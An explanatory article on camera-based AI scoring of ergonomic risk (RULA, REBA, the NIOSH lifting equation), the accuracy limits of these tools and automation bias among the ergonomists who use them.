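# Automation bias when ergonomists use AI risk scores

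## Ergonomic risk scores, AI scoring and automation bias

Ergonomics is the study of how to fit work to the people who do it. Ergonomists assess and redesign jobs, and a large part of the profession works on preventing musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries and chronic complaints of the muscles, joints, tendons or nerves, such as back pain or tendinitis. To compare jobs and decide which to change first, ergonomists use standard methods that give a posture or a lift a numerical score. For decades, people scored jobs by eye, on site or from a recording. Software can now estimate a worker's posture from video and apply the scoring method to produce an AI score.

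Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's own checking. Much of the early research on it concerned pilots, but the same concern applies to an ergonomist who sees a finished score before forming a view of the job. It is uncertain how far ergonomists defer to wrong scores. No published experiment seems to have tested them with deliberately wrong scores, so most of the evidence comes from other professions.

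### What an ergonomist does in an assessment

For example, an ergonomist may assess a packing station where workers lift boxes from a pallet onto a conveyor and two of them have sore backs. The ergonomist watches several cycles of the work, preferably with more than one worker, and usually films it. They then ask the workers where it hurts, which part of the shift is worst, and what they do when the line speeds up or a box arrives damaged. Next, they measure how high the pallet stands, how far people reach, what the boxes weigh and how hard someone has to push to free a stuck one. The ergonomist rates the risk only after these steps, and then proposes a change, perhaps a lift table that keeps the top layer of boxes at waist height.

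Before calculating a risk score, someone has to choose which task, worker and moment to rate. Someone then has to decide what the score means for that workstation and whether a lift table would help.

The best evidence on which tools ergonomists use dates from just before camera-based scoring spread. For *Assessment Methods Used by Certified Ergonomics Professionals* (2018), Lowe, Dempsey and Jones surveyed certified ergonomists in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They got 405 usable responses, a participation rate of 34%. Nearly all respondents had used a tape measure (96.0%) and a digital video camera (90.9%), and more than half had used a goniometer (a protractor for joints) and sensors for pushing and pulling force. Body discomfort maps, drawings on which workers mark where they feel pain, had been used by 61.5%.

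Of the respondents, 86.9% had used the NIOSH lifting equation, 80.0% RULA and 68.9% REBA. These figures are now dated, and they count anyone who had ever used a method, however rarely. Only about a quarter of respondents used any phone or tablet app for ergonomics. Lowe and colleagues found that RULA and REBA were still largely pencil-and-paper methods, whereas most users already ran the lifting equation in software. The three methods matter here because current AI products also compute them.

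### How RULA, REBA and the lifting equation produce a number

RULA (Rapid Upper Limb Assessment, 1993) and REBA (Rapid Entire Body Assessment, 2000) are one-page worksheets. The assessor picks one posture, normally the worst in the task, and gives each body region points based on how far it is from a neutral position. The assessor then uses lookup tables to combine the points into a single number.

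Of the two, REBA covers whole-body work more fully. The *REBA Employee Assessment Worksheet*, a widely circulated version of the form, gives an upright trunk 1 point, a trunk bent forward between 20 and 60 degrees 3 points, and a trunk bent beyond 60 degrees 4 points, with a further point each for twisting and for bending sideways. The neck and legs get points in the same way. The assessor combines these three scores using Table A, then adds up to 3 points for load and sudden force. Table B combines the scores for the upper arm, lower arm and wrist, and the assessor adds points for "coupling", meaning how good a grip the object allows, from 0 for a well-fitting handle to 3 for an unsafe hold. Table C then combines the two results. To this the assessor adds an activity score, with one point each for a posture held longer than a minute, for small movements repeated more than four times a minute,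 and for rapid large changes of posture or an unstable base.

Suppose the packer has a bent neck (2), a trunk at 45 degrees (3), both feet planted (1), arms well forward (3), elbows at a comfortable angle (1) and bent wrists (2). The box weighs 12 kg, its shallow hand slots give a poor but possible grip, and each lift is a quick, large change of posture. The sums below first include all of these factors, then the posture alone.

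| Step | All inputs | Posture only |
|---|---|---|
| Table A: neck, trunk, legs | 4 | 4 |
| Load over 10 kg | +2 | 0 |
| Table B: upper arm, lower arm, wrist | 4 | 4 |
| Poor grip | +2 | 0 |
| Table C: combines 6 and 6, or 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Activity | +1 | 0 |
| REBA score | 9 (high risk) | 4 (medium risk) |

The final score runs from 1 to 15 and is divided into five action levels. A score of 1 means negligible risk. A score of 2 or 3 means low risk, and the job may need a change. Scores from 4 to 7 mean medium risk, and the worksheet's instruction is to investigate further and change the job soon. Scores from 8 to 10 mean high risk, and the instruction is to investigate and make the change. Scores of 11 and above mean very high risk. The packer's posture is the same in both columns, but the instruction for one score is to act and for the other is to investigate further.

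RULA works in much the same way but concentrates on the arms and neck. The *RULA Employee Assessment Worksheet* scores wrist twist separately from wrist bend, and it scores the legs only on whether they are supported. On both halves of the form, the assessor adds points for force and for static or repeated muscle use. In The Ergonomics Center's *RULA Quick Reference Tables* (2020), a score of 1 or 2 means the posture is acceptable if the worker does not hold or repeat it for long periods, 3 or 4 calls for further investigation, 5 or 6 for investigation and changes soon, and 7, the maximum, for both immediately.

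The scores on these worksheets are ranks, so a job that scores 8 is worse than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. REBA describes one worker's worst posture at one point in time, with the left and right sides assessed separately, according to a guide by the consultancy ErgoPlus. A person has to decide whether that moment represents the job.

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) publishes the lifting equation as a way to estimate the risk of back injury from two-handed lifts. The user enters the weight of the object, how far the hands are from the ankles and from the floor, how far the load travels up or down, how far the worker turns to the side, how often and for how long the worker lifts, and how good the grip is. The equation needs no joint angles other than the turn to the side. Its main output is the recommended weight limit, the amount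 that most workers could lift over a shift without risk of a musculoskeletal disorder. Dividing the actual weight by that limit gives the lifting index, and an index above 1 exceeds the recommendation. If the limit for the packer's lift were 10 kg, the 12 kg box would have an index of 1.2. A composite version covers jobs that mix several lifts.

### From video to score

*Reliability and agreement during the Rapid Entire Body Assessment* (Balogh, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a good account of what the software does. It compared three human raters with TuMeke Risk Suite, a commercial product that professional ergonomists already use, on 21 short clips of veterinary staff X-raying horses' legs, filmed with one ordinary camera. With some variation between products, the software works like this.

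1. Someone films the task. A phone will do, and the clips in the veterinary study averaged about 25 seconds.
2. A neural network estimates where the worker's joints are in each frame. This is pose estimation, and it needs no markers or sensors on the body.
3. The software computes angles from the joint positions. Three points make an angle: with the shoulder at A, the elbow at B and the wrist at C, the elbow angle θ follows from cos θ = (BA · BC) / (|BA| |BC|), where BA and BC are the lines from the elbow to the other two joints.
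4. The software selects the frame with the highest estimated risk.
5. It converts the angles in that frame into worksheet points and looks up the score, just as a person with the form would.
6. It produces a report. TuMeke's includes the score, charts of the joint angles, suggestions for lowering the risk, and an overlay on the video that colours each part of the body by its level of risk.

Most of the uncertainty about posture enters at step 2. The trigonometry and the tables are exact, so the final whole number looks equally reliable whether the network had a clear view of the worker or a poor one. Iyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) cover 84 studies in *A scoping review on emerging technologies and automation of musculoskeletal ergonomic assessments*. They point out that a fixed camera can leave parts of the body out of view, and they suggest using several cameras, depth cameras or better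 algorithms. *Privacy-Preserving Industrial Ergonomics* (2026) adds the problems of unstable lighting and workers' privacy, and uses radar instead of a camera. Some systems fit the whole skeleton at once. According to Azumuta, a vendor, this keeps the body anatomically consistent when fixtures or the worker's own body hide some joints, and the software then smooths the movement from frame to frame. This is sensible engineering, but it also means the software can assign a position to a wrist hidden behind a box, then calculate an angle and a score from that position.

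Step 4 can also make the software's score differ from a human rater's. Both select the worst moment, but they may choose different ones and so score different postures. The software picks the highest risk estimate from hundreds of frames, each with some error, so it will tend to favour frames where the error raised the estimate. Smoothing reduces this tendency but doesn't remove it.

Vendors have also begun to remove the need to film a particular task. Intenseye offers continuous RULA and REBA scoring on every shift through a site's existing cameras, and contrasts this with an annual walkthrough that scores each job once. A job can therefore have a score before any ergonomist has looked at it.

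Posture is only part of the worksheet, and a person has traditionally supplied the rest. In the veterinary study, Balogh and colleagues entered three values into the software by hand: +1 for load, because the X-ray machine weighed 15 to 16 pounds; 0 for grip, because it had a good handle; and +1 for activity, because the staff moved rapidly in and out of position. If nobody supplies these values, the software may leave them out. *A fine-grained attention and geometric correspondence model for musculoskeletal risk classification* (2025) computed REBA scores for athletes from still images and fixed load and activity at zero because its images showed no load handling or movement. That is reasonable for a research dataset, but doing the same on the packing line would leave out three of the five points that separate the packer's 9 from a 4.

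Vendors say that people now fill in less of the form. TuMeke announced in April 2026 that its new version runs without manual inputs and also analyses grip, force, repetition and duration from video, according to BriefGlance's *TuMeke's New AI Aims to Fully Automate Workplace Safety Assessments* (2026), which drew on the company's press release. In the same month, its competitor VelocityEHS (2026) launched an AI assessment for hands and wrists, which it described as "undermeasured" until then. A camera can't measure a box's mass, so any figure for weight or force that comes from video alone is inferred from how the object looks or how the worker moves. Independent testing has also started on the lifting equation's inputs. *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI-Powered Ergonomic Assessments* (2025) compared a commercial system's estimates with motion capture for ten people lifting. People's reactions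 to the score are worth studying because *Evaluating the accuracy and feasibility of a commercial AI-powered ergonomic assessment system* (2026) found substantial errors in both joint angles and risk estimates in a product that ergonomics professionals called easy to use.

### Automation bias and the terms around it

Deference means adopting an automated output, or moving one's own rating towards it, whether or not the output is right. Over-reliance is the narrower case of accepting a wrong output when the person could have caught the error. For example, an ergonomist over-relies on the software if they watch a worker stoop and then accept a score that treats the worker as upright. If a software fault shifts every angle by a few degrees, too little for anyone to see, accepting the result is not over-reliance, because more vigilance would not have helped.

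Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. In the stooping case, the AI score is 3, low risk, and the ergonomist closes the file on a job that needed a lift table. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. Suppose the software does not measure pinch grip. The report marks the trunk red, so the ergonomist spends the visit on the trunk and nobody looks at the hands, although the workers pinch a thin plastic edge hundreds of times a shift. Omission errors are probably harder to discover afterwards, because a wrong score stays in the file, where someone can question it.

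Anchoring is the pull of a number already seen on the estimate a person then makes. It differs from plain acceptance in that the person does carry out an assessment, and may sincerely regard the result as independent. One clip from the veterinary study gives an idea of how much room there is for it. The practising ergonomist scored it 5 in all three sessions, which is medium risk, and the software scored it 9, which is high. The ergonomist could not see the software's scores. Had the 9 come first, a rating of 7 would have been easy to write down and easy to defend, and the finished worksheet would have given no hint of where the extra two points came from. (Nobody knows which score was better. The two may have rated different moments in the clip, and Balogh and colleagues did not test either against a true measurement.)

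It can still be reasonable to use a good score. Human raters also disagree with one another about REBA scores, so an ergonomist's unaided score is not a gold standard. Relying on the software is justified when the ergonomist has reason to think its estimate is at least as good as their own for that kind of task, body part and camera view. For example, if a system has tested well on trunk angles, its estimate from a clear side view may well deserve more weight than an ergonomist's quick visual estimate at the end of a long day, but its estimate for a half-hidden wrist may deserve very little.

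Justified use and over-reliance can look identical, because an ergonomist who checked a correct score and one who never looked at the video will both have signed the same number. A high rate of agreement between experts and software is therefore weak evidence about the experts' judgement. Studying over-reliance requires cases where the score is known to be wrong and the assessor had the means to notice the error.

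Ergonomists can also make the opposite error and ignore good advice, which researchers call under-reliance or disuse. For example, the software detects a deep bend that lasts half a second, but the ergonomist misses it while blinking or taking notes. The software's score of 9 is correct, but the ergonomist reports a 5 because the worker "looked comfortable". The harm to the worker is the same as in a commission error. Any remedy for over-reliance must also guard against under-reliance, because an assessor who learns to distrust every score will reject correct scores along with wrong ones.

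Displacement of judgement is a wider term than any of these. It covers every case in which the score settles a question that the expert should have settled, and it does not require a lapse by any individual. For example, a company might send its ergonomist only to jobs that the software scores at 8 or above. The ergonomist could check each of those scores carefully and still never see the packing line, which the software had scored at 4 without data on the weight of the boxes or the poor grip.

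## Checking how accurate an AI score is and what it leaves out

An assessor can ask five questions to judge an AI tool's scores. Does the tool give the same score when someone assesses the same job again? Do its scores agree with a more trustworthy reference? How much does the result depend on the camera's position? Which hazards does the tool measure? Do people in high-scoring jobs get hurt more often? A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others, and most published tests cover only one or two.

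### Repeatability and agreement with an expert

The veterinary study that compared TuMeke's software with three human raters addressed the first two questions. Balogh and colleagues chose raters with very different levels of experience. The novice was a PhD student with two years in ergonomics research, the intermediate rater was an assistant professor with ten, and the expert was a practising ergonomist with more than 15 years of fieldwork. Each rater scored all 21 clips three times, at least a week apart and in a new random order, without seeing anyone else's scores. The researchers also ran the clips through the software more than once.

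They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient. It is 1 when a rater gives each clip the same score every time, and it falls towards 0 as the rater's inconsistency swamps the differences between clips. For agreement between a person and the software they used weighted kappa, which builds on this formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the agreement the researchers observed, and Pe is the agreement they would expect by chance. The weighting gives partial credit when two scores are close, so a disagreement between 7 and 8 lowers kappa much less than one between 5 and 9. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

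| Rater | Repeatability of REBA score | Repeatability of risk level | Agreement with software on REBA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Expert | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Software | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The software's 1.00 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers gave it identical files, and a program with no random element returns the same output for the same file even when that output is wrong. Two ergonomists who assess a packing line in different weeks will each film it themselves, from slightly different spots and probably with a different worker in the picture. The study did not test whether the software's scores stay consistent across such videos. The result is still useful, because the novice often rated the same clip differently from one session to the next, while the software's ratings stayed the same.

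The expert scored one clip 5 every time and the software scored it 9 every time, so at least one of them was wrong about the worst posture. The other two raters averaged 5.7 and 6.3, also well below the software.

The software also tended to give higher scores than the expert. It scored above the expert's average on 14 clips, below it on 2 and level with it on 5, and its mean score was about 1.2 points higher. On seven clips, the expert rated the risk medium in every session and the software rated it high. If the expert was right, an employer who followed the software would spend money on some jobs that could have waited, which is a better mistake than leaving workers exposed.

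Part of the gap arose because the people and the software had scored different moments. In a fourth round, the three people scored the still frames that the software had picked. The expert's agreement with the software rose for the total score and for most body parts.

| Part of the score | Kappa, each choosing a moment | Kappa, same frame |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Trunk | 0.24 | 0.63 |
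| Upper arm | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Lower arm | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Neck | −0.27 | 0.18 |
| Wrist | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| Final REBA score | 0.25 | 0.35 |

When scoring the same picture, the expert and the software agreed reasonably well about the trunk, legs and upper arm, but not at all about the wrist. Balogh and colleagues suggest that a person may need to verify the software's scores for the wrist, lower arm and neck. The three people agreed with one another more about the wrist than about any other body part (0.74), so the software was the outlier. The people could still have shared an error, because every clip showed the work from the side or at an angle, and those views distort the wrist for people too.

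Two features of the study limit what we can conclude about the product. First, every score lay between 5 and 10. Coefficients of this kind tend to be lower when the cases are similar, so agreement might have been better across a mix of easy and demanding jobs. The narrow range also means the study can't show how often the software wrongly rates a job as low risk. Second, the researchers entered the load, grip and activity points by hand, so they tested only how the software scores posture.

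### Whether human ratings are a fair reference

The software's agreement of 0.25 with one person doesn't measure its accuracy, and Balogh and colleagues don't claim that it does. The three people in the veterinary study also agreed poorly with one another, with a coefficient of 0.36 for the REBA score and 0.22 for the risk level. Only one of them was an expert, and nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed with the first or with the software.

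Experienced ergonomists don't agree much better than raters of mixed experience. The clearest evidence is *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment* (2023), in which twelve Swedish ergonomists averaging 13 years' experience assessed ten filmed tasks, using six methods for repetitive hand work. The ergonomists had trained on the methods for three weeks, the videos combined two to four camera angles with close-ups of the hands, and the researchers supplied the weights, the rest breaks and the workers' own discomfort ratings. Even so, weighted kappa between the ergonomists ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 depending on the method, with every task set to the same duration. When the ergonomists repeated the exercise at least four weeks later, their agreement with their own earlier ratings was only slightly higher, at 0.16 to 0.58.

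These methods were not RULA or REBA, so the comparison with the software's 0.25 is rough, but it suggests that TuMeke's software disagreed with the expert about as much as experienced ergonomists disagree with each other. *Systematic Comparison of OWAS, RULA, and REBA Based on a Literature Review* (Kee, 2022) cites similar figures for beginners, with a kappa of 0.20 for RULA and 0.26 for REBA among 50 new raters.

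An older review, *Systematic evaluation of observational methods assessing biomechanical exposures at work* (2010), was more favorable to human observers. It covered 30 methods and judged repeatability mostly good or moderate where it had been tested. Observers did best on large, clearly visible postures and had more trouble with the wrist, the hand and rotation of the trunk. Human observation and camera-based scoring therefore seem to be weak in much the same areas, so an ergonomist who confirms a wrist score by watching the video may add very little assurance that it is correct.

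A vendor's claim that its product agrees with experts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many experts there were and how well they agreed with each other. A panel is a better reference than one person. In the Swedish study, three specialists with more than 20 years' experience rated the tasks separately, discussed their differences until they agreed, and repeated the process three months later. The twelve ergonomists' agreement with that panel ranged from 0.31 to 0.54.

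### Joint angles against motion capture

Motion capture lets ergonomists check an AI's posture estimates against a measurement instead of a second opinion. A standard system uses several cameras to track reflective markers on the person's body and calculates the joint positions in three dimensions. This can show whether a posture estimate is off by 3 degrees or by 30, but it can't determine the right REBA score for a job.

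Scataglini, Fontinovo and colleagues (2025) give the most favourable summary in *A Systematic Review of the Accuracy, Validity, and Reliability*, which covers 20 studies of camera systems with and without markers. They report position errors of 0.5 to 1.5 mm for marker-based systems and 5 to 20 mm for markerless ones. They also cite markerless RULA and REBA results that matched the reference up to 89% of the time, with a kappa of up to 0.71, and conclude that markerless capture is a feasible alternative to traditional assessment.

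The individual studies vary more than that summary implies. One had joint position errors of 4.4 to 23.4 cm, and others had typical angle errors of 5 to 14 degrees. "Markerless" is also a broad category that includes depth cameras, multi-camera rigs and a phone on a tripod. Only six of the 20 studies reported reliability statistics, and Scataglini and colleagues rate the certainty of that evidence as low.

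The effect of a 10-degree error depends on how close the true angle is to a scoring threshold. On the REBA worksheet, a trunk at 40 degrees scores the same if the software reads it as 30 or 50. A trunk at 55 degrees that the software reads as 65 crosses a threshold and gains a point, which may raise the action level once the lookup tables are applied. The average angle error is therefore of little use for predicting how often the final score will be wrong. Ergonomists can learn more by asking a vendor how often the product put a job in the wrong action level, and whether that level was too high or too low.

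Independent results for a commercial product are less encouraging. In the first part of *Evaluating the accuracy and feasibility of a commercial AI-powered ergonomic assessment system*, researchers compared the product's output from three camera placements with 3D motion capture of ten people. Joint angle errors were largest at the left elbow and both wrists, and results varied considerably between camera setups. Ergonomics professionals who tried the system on car assembly had similar concerns about cluttered workplaces and fine hand movements. The result is exploratory because it covers only ten people and one product. Unlike the veterinary study, though, it includes a physical reference measurement, and both studies point to the wrist as a weak spot.

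### What a 90% accuracy figure means

Some published figures are much higher. In *Meta-analysis of AI posture recognition for work-related musculoskeletal disorders prevention*, Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2026) pooled 26 studies of systems that classify work postures and found values of 85% to 95% on five measures of performance. The two most relevant here are sensitivity, the share of risky postures that the system flags, and specificity, the share of safe postures that it does not flag. Both were about 93% in the researchers' preferred analysis.

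In these studies, a system's output is correct if it matches a label, which came from a scoring method such as RULA or from a list of postures that researchers consider unsafe. A system can reach 93% accuracy without anyone having checked whether the label was right or whether the workers were in pain. Many of the systems used sensors on the body or in the shoes rather than a camera.

Gorce and Jacquier-Bret rated the overall certainty of the evidence as very low and judged all 26 studies to be at high risk of bias. None had tested its system on an independent group of people, some had not clearly separated training data from test data, and several had very few participants, including two studies with only two each. The studies also differed so much that an average of their results has little meaning. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret advised caution about using the systems in real workplaces.

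Even if a 93% accuracy figure is correct, the system can still miss risky postures and give many false warnings. Suppose a system with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity checks 1,000 postures, of which 100 are risky. It flags 93 of the risky ones and misses 7. It also flags 63 of the 900 safe ones, so about four in ten of its warnings are false. That share depends on the mix of postures, so a vendor's test result may not hold at a site where most of the work is light.

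### Where the camera stands

The camera's position can change a joint-angle estimate even when the person doesn't move. In a test for *Markerless Pose Estimation for Resistance Training Technique Assessment* (2026), a lifter held a squat still while someone carried the camera about 270 degrees around them. The estimated knee angle changed substantially, and because the real angle was fixed, all of that change was error. The effect was strongest when the lifter stood inside a power rack, whose frame hid parts of the legs. A conveyor, a pallet or a machine guard could hide a packer's legs in the same way.

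An assessor can repeat this test at work with almost no equipment. A colleague holds a typical posture at the real workstation while the assessor films it from each place where a camera could reasonably be placed. If the scores differ by more than the assessor could tolerate when comparing two jobs, the assessor has to keep the camera in a fixed position and record that position with the score. Otherwise, a site that films a workstation before and after a change could mistake the effect of a new camera angle for an improvement.

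For lifting, the side view has been the most accurate so far, based on *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI-Powered Ergonomic Assessments*. A moving camera did worst in that comparison, which is a practical problem because walking around with a phone is the natural way to film a job. A side view shows how far the hands are in front of the body. From the front, that distance runs along the line of sight, so the software has to infer it.

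Two methods can give similar total scores but differ on individual body parts. In *2D Pose Estimation vs. Inertial Measurement Unit-Based Motion Capture in Ergonomics*, a 2025 study of dental assistants, video and body-worn sensors gave similar overall RULA scores, but the sensors tended to find larger deviations in the arms and wrists, while the video put more emphasis on the neck and trunk. An ergonomist who used the totals to rank jobs might not notice this difference, but one who used the body-part scores to choose between a new chair and a new instrument handle could buy the wrong one.

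### How a small error in reach can pass an unsafe lift

The NIOSH lifting equation makes it possible to follow a measurement error all the way to a decision. In metric units, the recommended weight limit (RWL) is:

RWL = 23 kg × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM

The 23 kg limit is for an ideal lift. Each multiplier is at most 1 and lowers the limit as the lift moves away from the ideal.

| Multiplier | What it depends on | Value |
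|---|---|---|
| HM | H, the horizontal distance from the ankles to the hands, in cm | 25 / H (1 if H is 25 or less) |
| VM | V, the height of the hands above the floor, in cm | 1 minus 0.003 for each cm that V is above or below 75 |
| DM | D, the vertical distance the load travels, in cm | 0.82 + 4.5 / D (1 if D is 25 or less) |
| AM | A, the angle of the turn to the side, in degrees | 1 − 0.0032 × A |
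| FM | How often and for how long the worker lifts | From a table |
| CM | Quality of the grip | From a table |

Suppose a worker lifts 14 kg with the hands 45 cm in front of the ankles, and the lift is otherwise ideal, so the other multipliers are 1. The limit is 23 × 25/45 = 12.78 kg. The lifting index is 14/12.78 = 1.10, so the lift exceeds the recommendation. Now suppose the software estimates the reach at 38 cm. The limit becomes 23 × 25/38 = 15.1 kg, the index becomes 0.93, and the lift wrongly passes.

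In this example the index equals 14 × H / 575, so it is proportional to the reach, H. It crosses 1 at a reach of 41 cm, and an error of just over 4 cm is enough to change the result. Errors in height matter less, because a 10 cm error in the height of the hands changes VM by only 0.03.

A commercial product has also erred in this direction. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI-Powered Ergonomic Assessments*, the system made significant errors in the horizontal and vertical distances, and on average it set the weight limit too high and the lifting index too low. TuMeke's REBA scores in the veterinary study were, if anything, too cautious, but it would be dangerous to assume from this that AI scores are cautious in general. Ergonomists have to establish the direction of the error separately for each product and scoring method.

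Researchers are working on better estimates of reach. Rajabi, Ojelade and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Ergonomic Assessment of Manual Lifting Tasks*, built an experimental system that doesn't rely on a skeleton. One model finds the hands, shoes and box in each frame from a typed description, a second traces their outlines, and a third estimates H and V from the sequence of frames. They tested it on 32 young adults who lifted boxes from the floor or knee height to hip height. For each person, they used a version trained on data from the other 31.

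The best setups, which used several synchronised cameras, had average errors of about 6 to 8 cm in horizontal reach, so the 7 cm error in the worked example is typical of them. With one camera and no outlines, the average error reached 12 cm at the start of the lift and nearly 17 cm at the end. The researchers also gave the system the exact dimensions of the box, which it needed as a scale, and worked in a laboratory with even lighting and a plain background. Measuring reach accurately would be harder in a loading bay with mixed parcels.

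A University of Waterloo study, *Concurrent validity of automated computer vision-based ergonomic risk assessments* (Larson, Friedel and colleagues, 2025), had a more favourable result. The researchers filmed 40 people lifting from the floor to shoulder height, at a slow and a fast pace, and compared a single-camera product from Inseer with an eight-camera laboratory system. From most camera angles, the recommended weight limits differed by less than 1 kg, and the side views were the most consistent. That is accurate enough to be useful. In the worked example, a limit that was 1 kg too high would give an index of 1.02, and the software would still have flagged the lift.

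The inputs to those limits were less accurate than the limits themselves. The single-camera software overestimated the vertical travel and the turn to the side, which lowers the limit. It also underestimated the hand locations, which would have raised the limit where it made the reach look shorter. Some of the errors therefore probably cancelled out, but they might not in a lift with a long reach and little vertical travel. Larson and colleagues call for tests on a wider range of lifts and warn that their result may not apply to other pose estimation models.

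The two studies of commercial lifting tools don't really conflict, because accuracy depends on the product, task and camera view. An assessor who can't find a test on a similar job can at least check the reach, the input to which the score is most sensitive, with a tape measure in less than a minute.

### Hazards that never reach the score

Even when the software measures correctly, a score can mislead because it leaves out an important hazard. *The Hidden Gaps in AI-Powered Safety Solutions*, a mid-2025 article in Occupational Health & Safety, illustrates this with a filing cabinet. The author had a colleague run several versions of the same task through their team's biomechanics software, which divides the demand of a task by what a worker can manage. The team's goal is that at least 75% of workers can do a task acceptably, and a ratio above 1 means that the task fails.

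| Task | Demand/capacity ratio |
|---|---|
| Open an empty bottom drawer | 0.47 |
| Open the empty drawer 25 times | 0.48 |
| Open a full drawer | 1.06 |
| Open the full drawer with two fingers | 1.33 |
| Open the full drawer from the side with two fingers | 2.95 |

The first and third tasks could look almost the same on video. The worker bends to the same handle and pulls in the same direction, but the full drawer takes about 30 pounds of force. The article predicts that a tool without force data would rate the 25 pulls on the empty drawer as the greater risk, because video shows repetition but not force.

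The author leads a team of ergonomists whose services compete to some extent with automated scoring. The ratios also come from one model, not from counts of injured office workers, and the prediction about AI tools did not come from testing any product. But the basic point about force is hard to dispute. According to the article, most of the programs the team had looked at let the user skip the force data or enter an estimate. TuMeke's newer version needs no manual inputs, which makes the problem less visible but doesn't necessarily solve it. An assessor can test whether a score leaves out load by filming the same person moving an empty box and then a full one, as nearly as possible in the same way. If the score is the same for both, it doesn't account for the load.

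Video tools can also miss grip and hand posture, because clothing, tools and the worker's own body often hide the fingers and wrists. This matters because a pinch between two fingertips loads the hand very differently from a full grasp. According to the article, video tools will disappoint workplaces with a lot of hand-intensive work, and the poor wrist results in the veterinary and motion capture studies support that.

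Twisting and sideways reaching are also difficult to assess, because a single camera flattens the scene and a turn of the trunk may look like a small change in shoulder width. The article reports finding no AI model that was good at assessing loads in three dimensions, so the tools almost always ignored or underestimated the risk from twisting, one-handed loads and pushes to the side. A packing line worker who turns from pallet to conveyor hundreds of times a shift is exposed to this kind of risk.

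Even when the software measures everything in the frame correctly, its score describes only the person in the video and may not apply to workers of other sizes. If that person is 5 feet 10 inches tall and the bench suits them, the score will be low, even if a colleague of 5 feet 2 inches has to work at the same bench with raised shoulders. An ergonomist who watches only one worker won't see the colleague's posture either, but can measure the bench and work out whom it will fit. The software needs another video to assess the colleague, and it can't estimate whether lowering the bench would help until somebody has lowered it.

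Some gaps come from the worksheets themselves, so better cameras will not fix them. Kee points out that neither RULA nor REBA accounts for recovery time, the duration of exposure, vibration, environmental conditions such as cold, or psychosocial factors such as pressure and lack of control. Even a perfectly accurate RULA score would therefore miss the risk of hand injury from a vibrating grinder. RULA also leaves out grip, and its force scale is coarse, with thresholds at 2 kg and 10 kg, so loads of 12 kg and 30 kg can fall into the same category.

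For each hazard at the workstation, it helps to ask whether the tool measured it, a person typed it in, or nobody assessed it. Reports don't always make it easy to tell the last two cases from a hazard that is absent. For example, a zero for grip could mean that the handle is good or that the field was left empty.

### Whether the scores predict injury

Employers buy ergonomic scores to prevent injuries, so the most important question is whether people in high-scoring jobs later develop more disorders. Occupational Health & Safety's article argues that developers use "validation" to mean how well their software captures movement, and that none of the tools had yet been shown to predict strains and sprains. No study published since appears to have followed workers with AI scores to see who was injured.

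For now, the case for AI scores rests on evidence for the methods they automate, which is positive but limited. Kee's review found that 13 of 14 validation studies supported RULA and 7 of 8 supported REBA. Most of that support is indirect, because many of the studies compared the scores with discomfort, muscle activity, how long a person could hold a posture, or expert opinion. Across RULA, REBA and a third method, OWAS, Kee counted ten studies that looked at disorders or their symptoms, and nine relied on questionnaires.

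Questionnaires about present symptoms are a weak test of prediction. Workers whose backs hurt may already have moved to lighter jobs, which would make the heavy jobs look safer than they are. Pain may also make workers move more stiffly, which would change the posture the assessor scores. The results also vary, and one construction study in the review found a correlation with symptoms of only 0.1 for RULA and 0.46 for REBA.

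The remaining study, Kee's own, used cases that doctors had diagnosed among workers in car manufacturing, car parts and construction. Both methods' action levels were statistically significantly associated with disorders. The percentage concordance was 44.8% for RULA and 22.1% for REBA. To calculate concordance, each case with a disorder is paired with each case without one, and the result is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the case with the disorder. A figure below 50% doesn't necessarily mean a method does worse than chance, because with only four or five action levels many pairs tie, and ties don't count as concordant. RULA's finer grand score, which produces fewer ties, reached 52.4%. Kee describes RULA's 44.8% as not high and calls for a method more closely linked to disorders.

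Methods designed for the hands may predict injury better. *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment* describes the predictive ability of five of its six methods as reasonably good, although some of that evidence is indirect. But experienced ergonomists agreed poorly when using these methods, so a sound method can still give an unreliable score in practice. This is an argument for automation, because software that applied such a method consistently and measured the hands properly might predict injury better than people using the same worksheet. Continuous scoring could also help, because postures over a whole shift probably reflect a worker's exposure better than the single worst moment does.

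Testing whether AI scores predict pain or injury would take a prospective study, in which researchers score the jobs first and record outcomes afterwards. This is feasible, since *Work-site musculoskeletal pain risk estimates by trained observers* used the design with 1,745 workers, whose tasks trained observers had rated from video as low, moderate or high risk. Until someone does the same with AI scores, a score of 9 is a reason to look at a job before one that scores 4, but it does not give the probability of injury, and a low score is not evidence that the job is safe.

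## Whether professionals defer to automated scores

Errors in AI scores do less damage if ergonomists catch them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether ergonomists or other safety professionals do. The direct evidence on ergonomists is their opinions of the software. The relevant experiments come from aviation, medicine and a few other fields where people make judgements with a computer's answer in front of them.

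### What ergonomists think of the software

The second half of *Evaluating the accuracy and feasibility of a commercial AI-powered ergonomic assessment system* comes closest to addressing whether professionals defer to automated scores. The researchers interviewed ten ergonomics professionals, who found the product easy to use but doubted its reliability, particularly for fine hand movements. Their doubt was justified, since the motion capture half of the study found large wrist errors.

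Interviews can show what ergonomists think of a tool, but not what they do with a particular score. An ergonomist who knows that the software is unreliable for hands still has to notice, often when short of time, that a score depends on a half-hidden wrist. They then have to work out a better wrist score and overrule the software. The interviews don't show how often, if ever, ergonomists do this.

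People in other professions have followed advice they had reason to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable.

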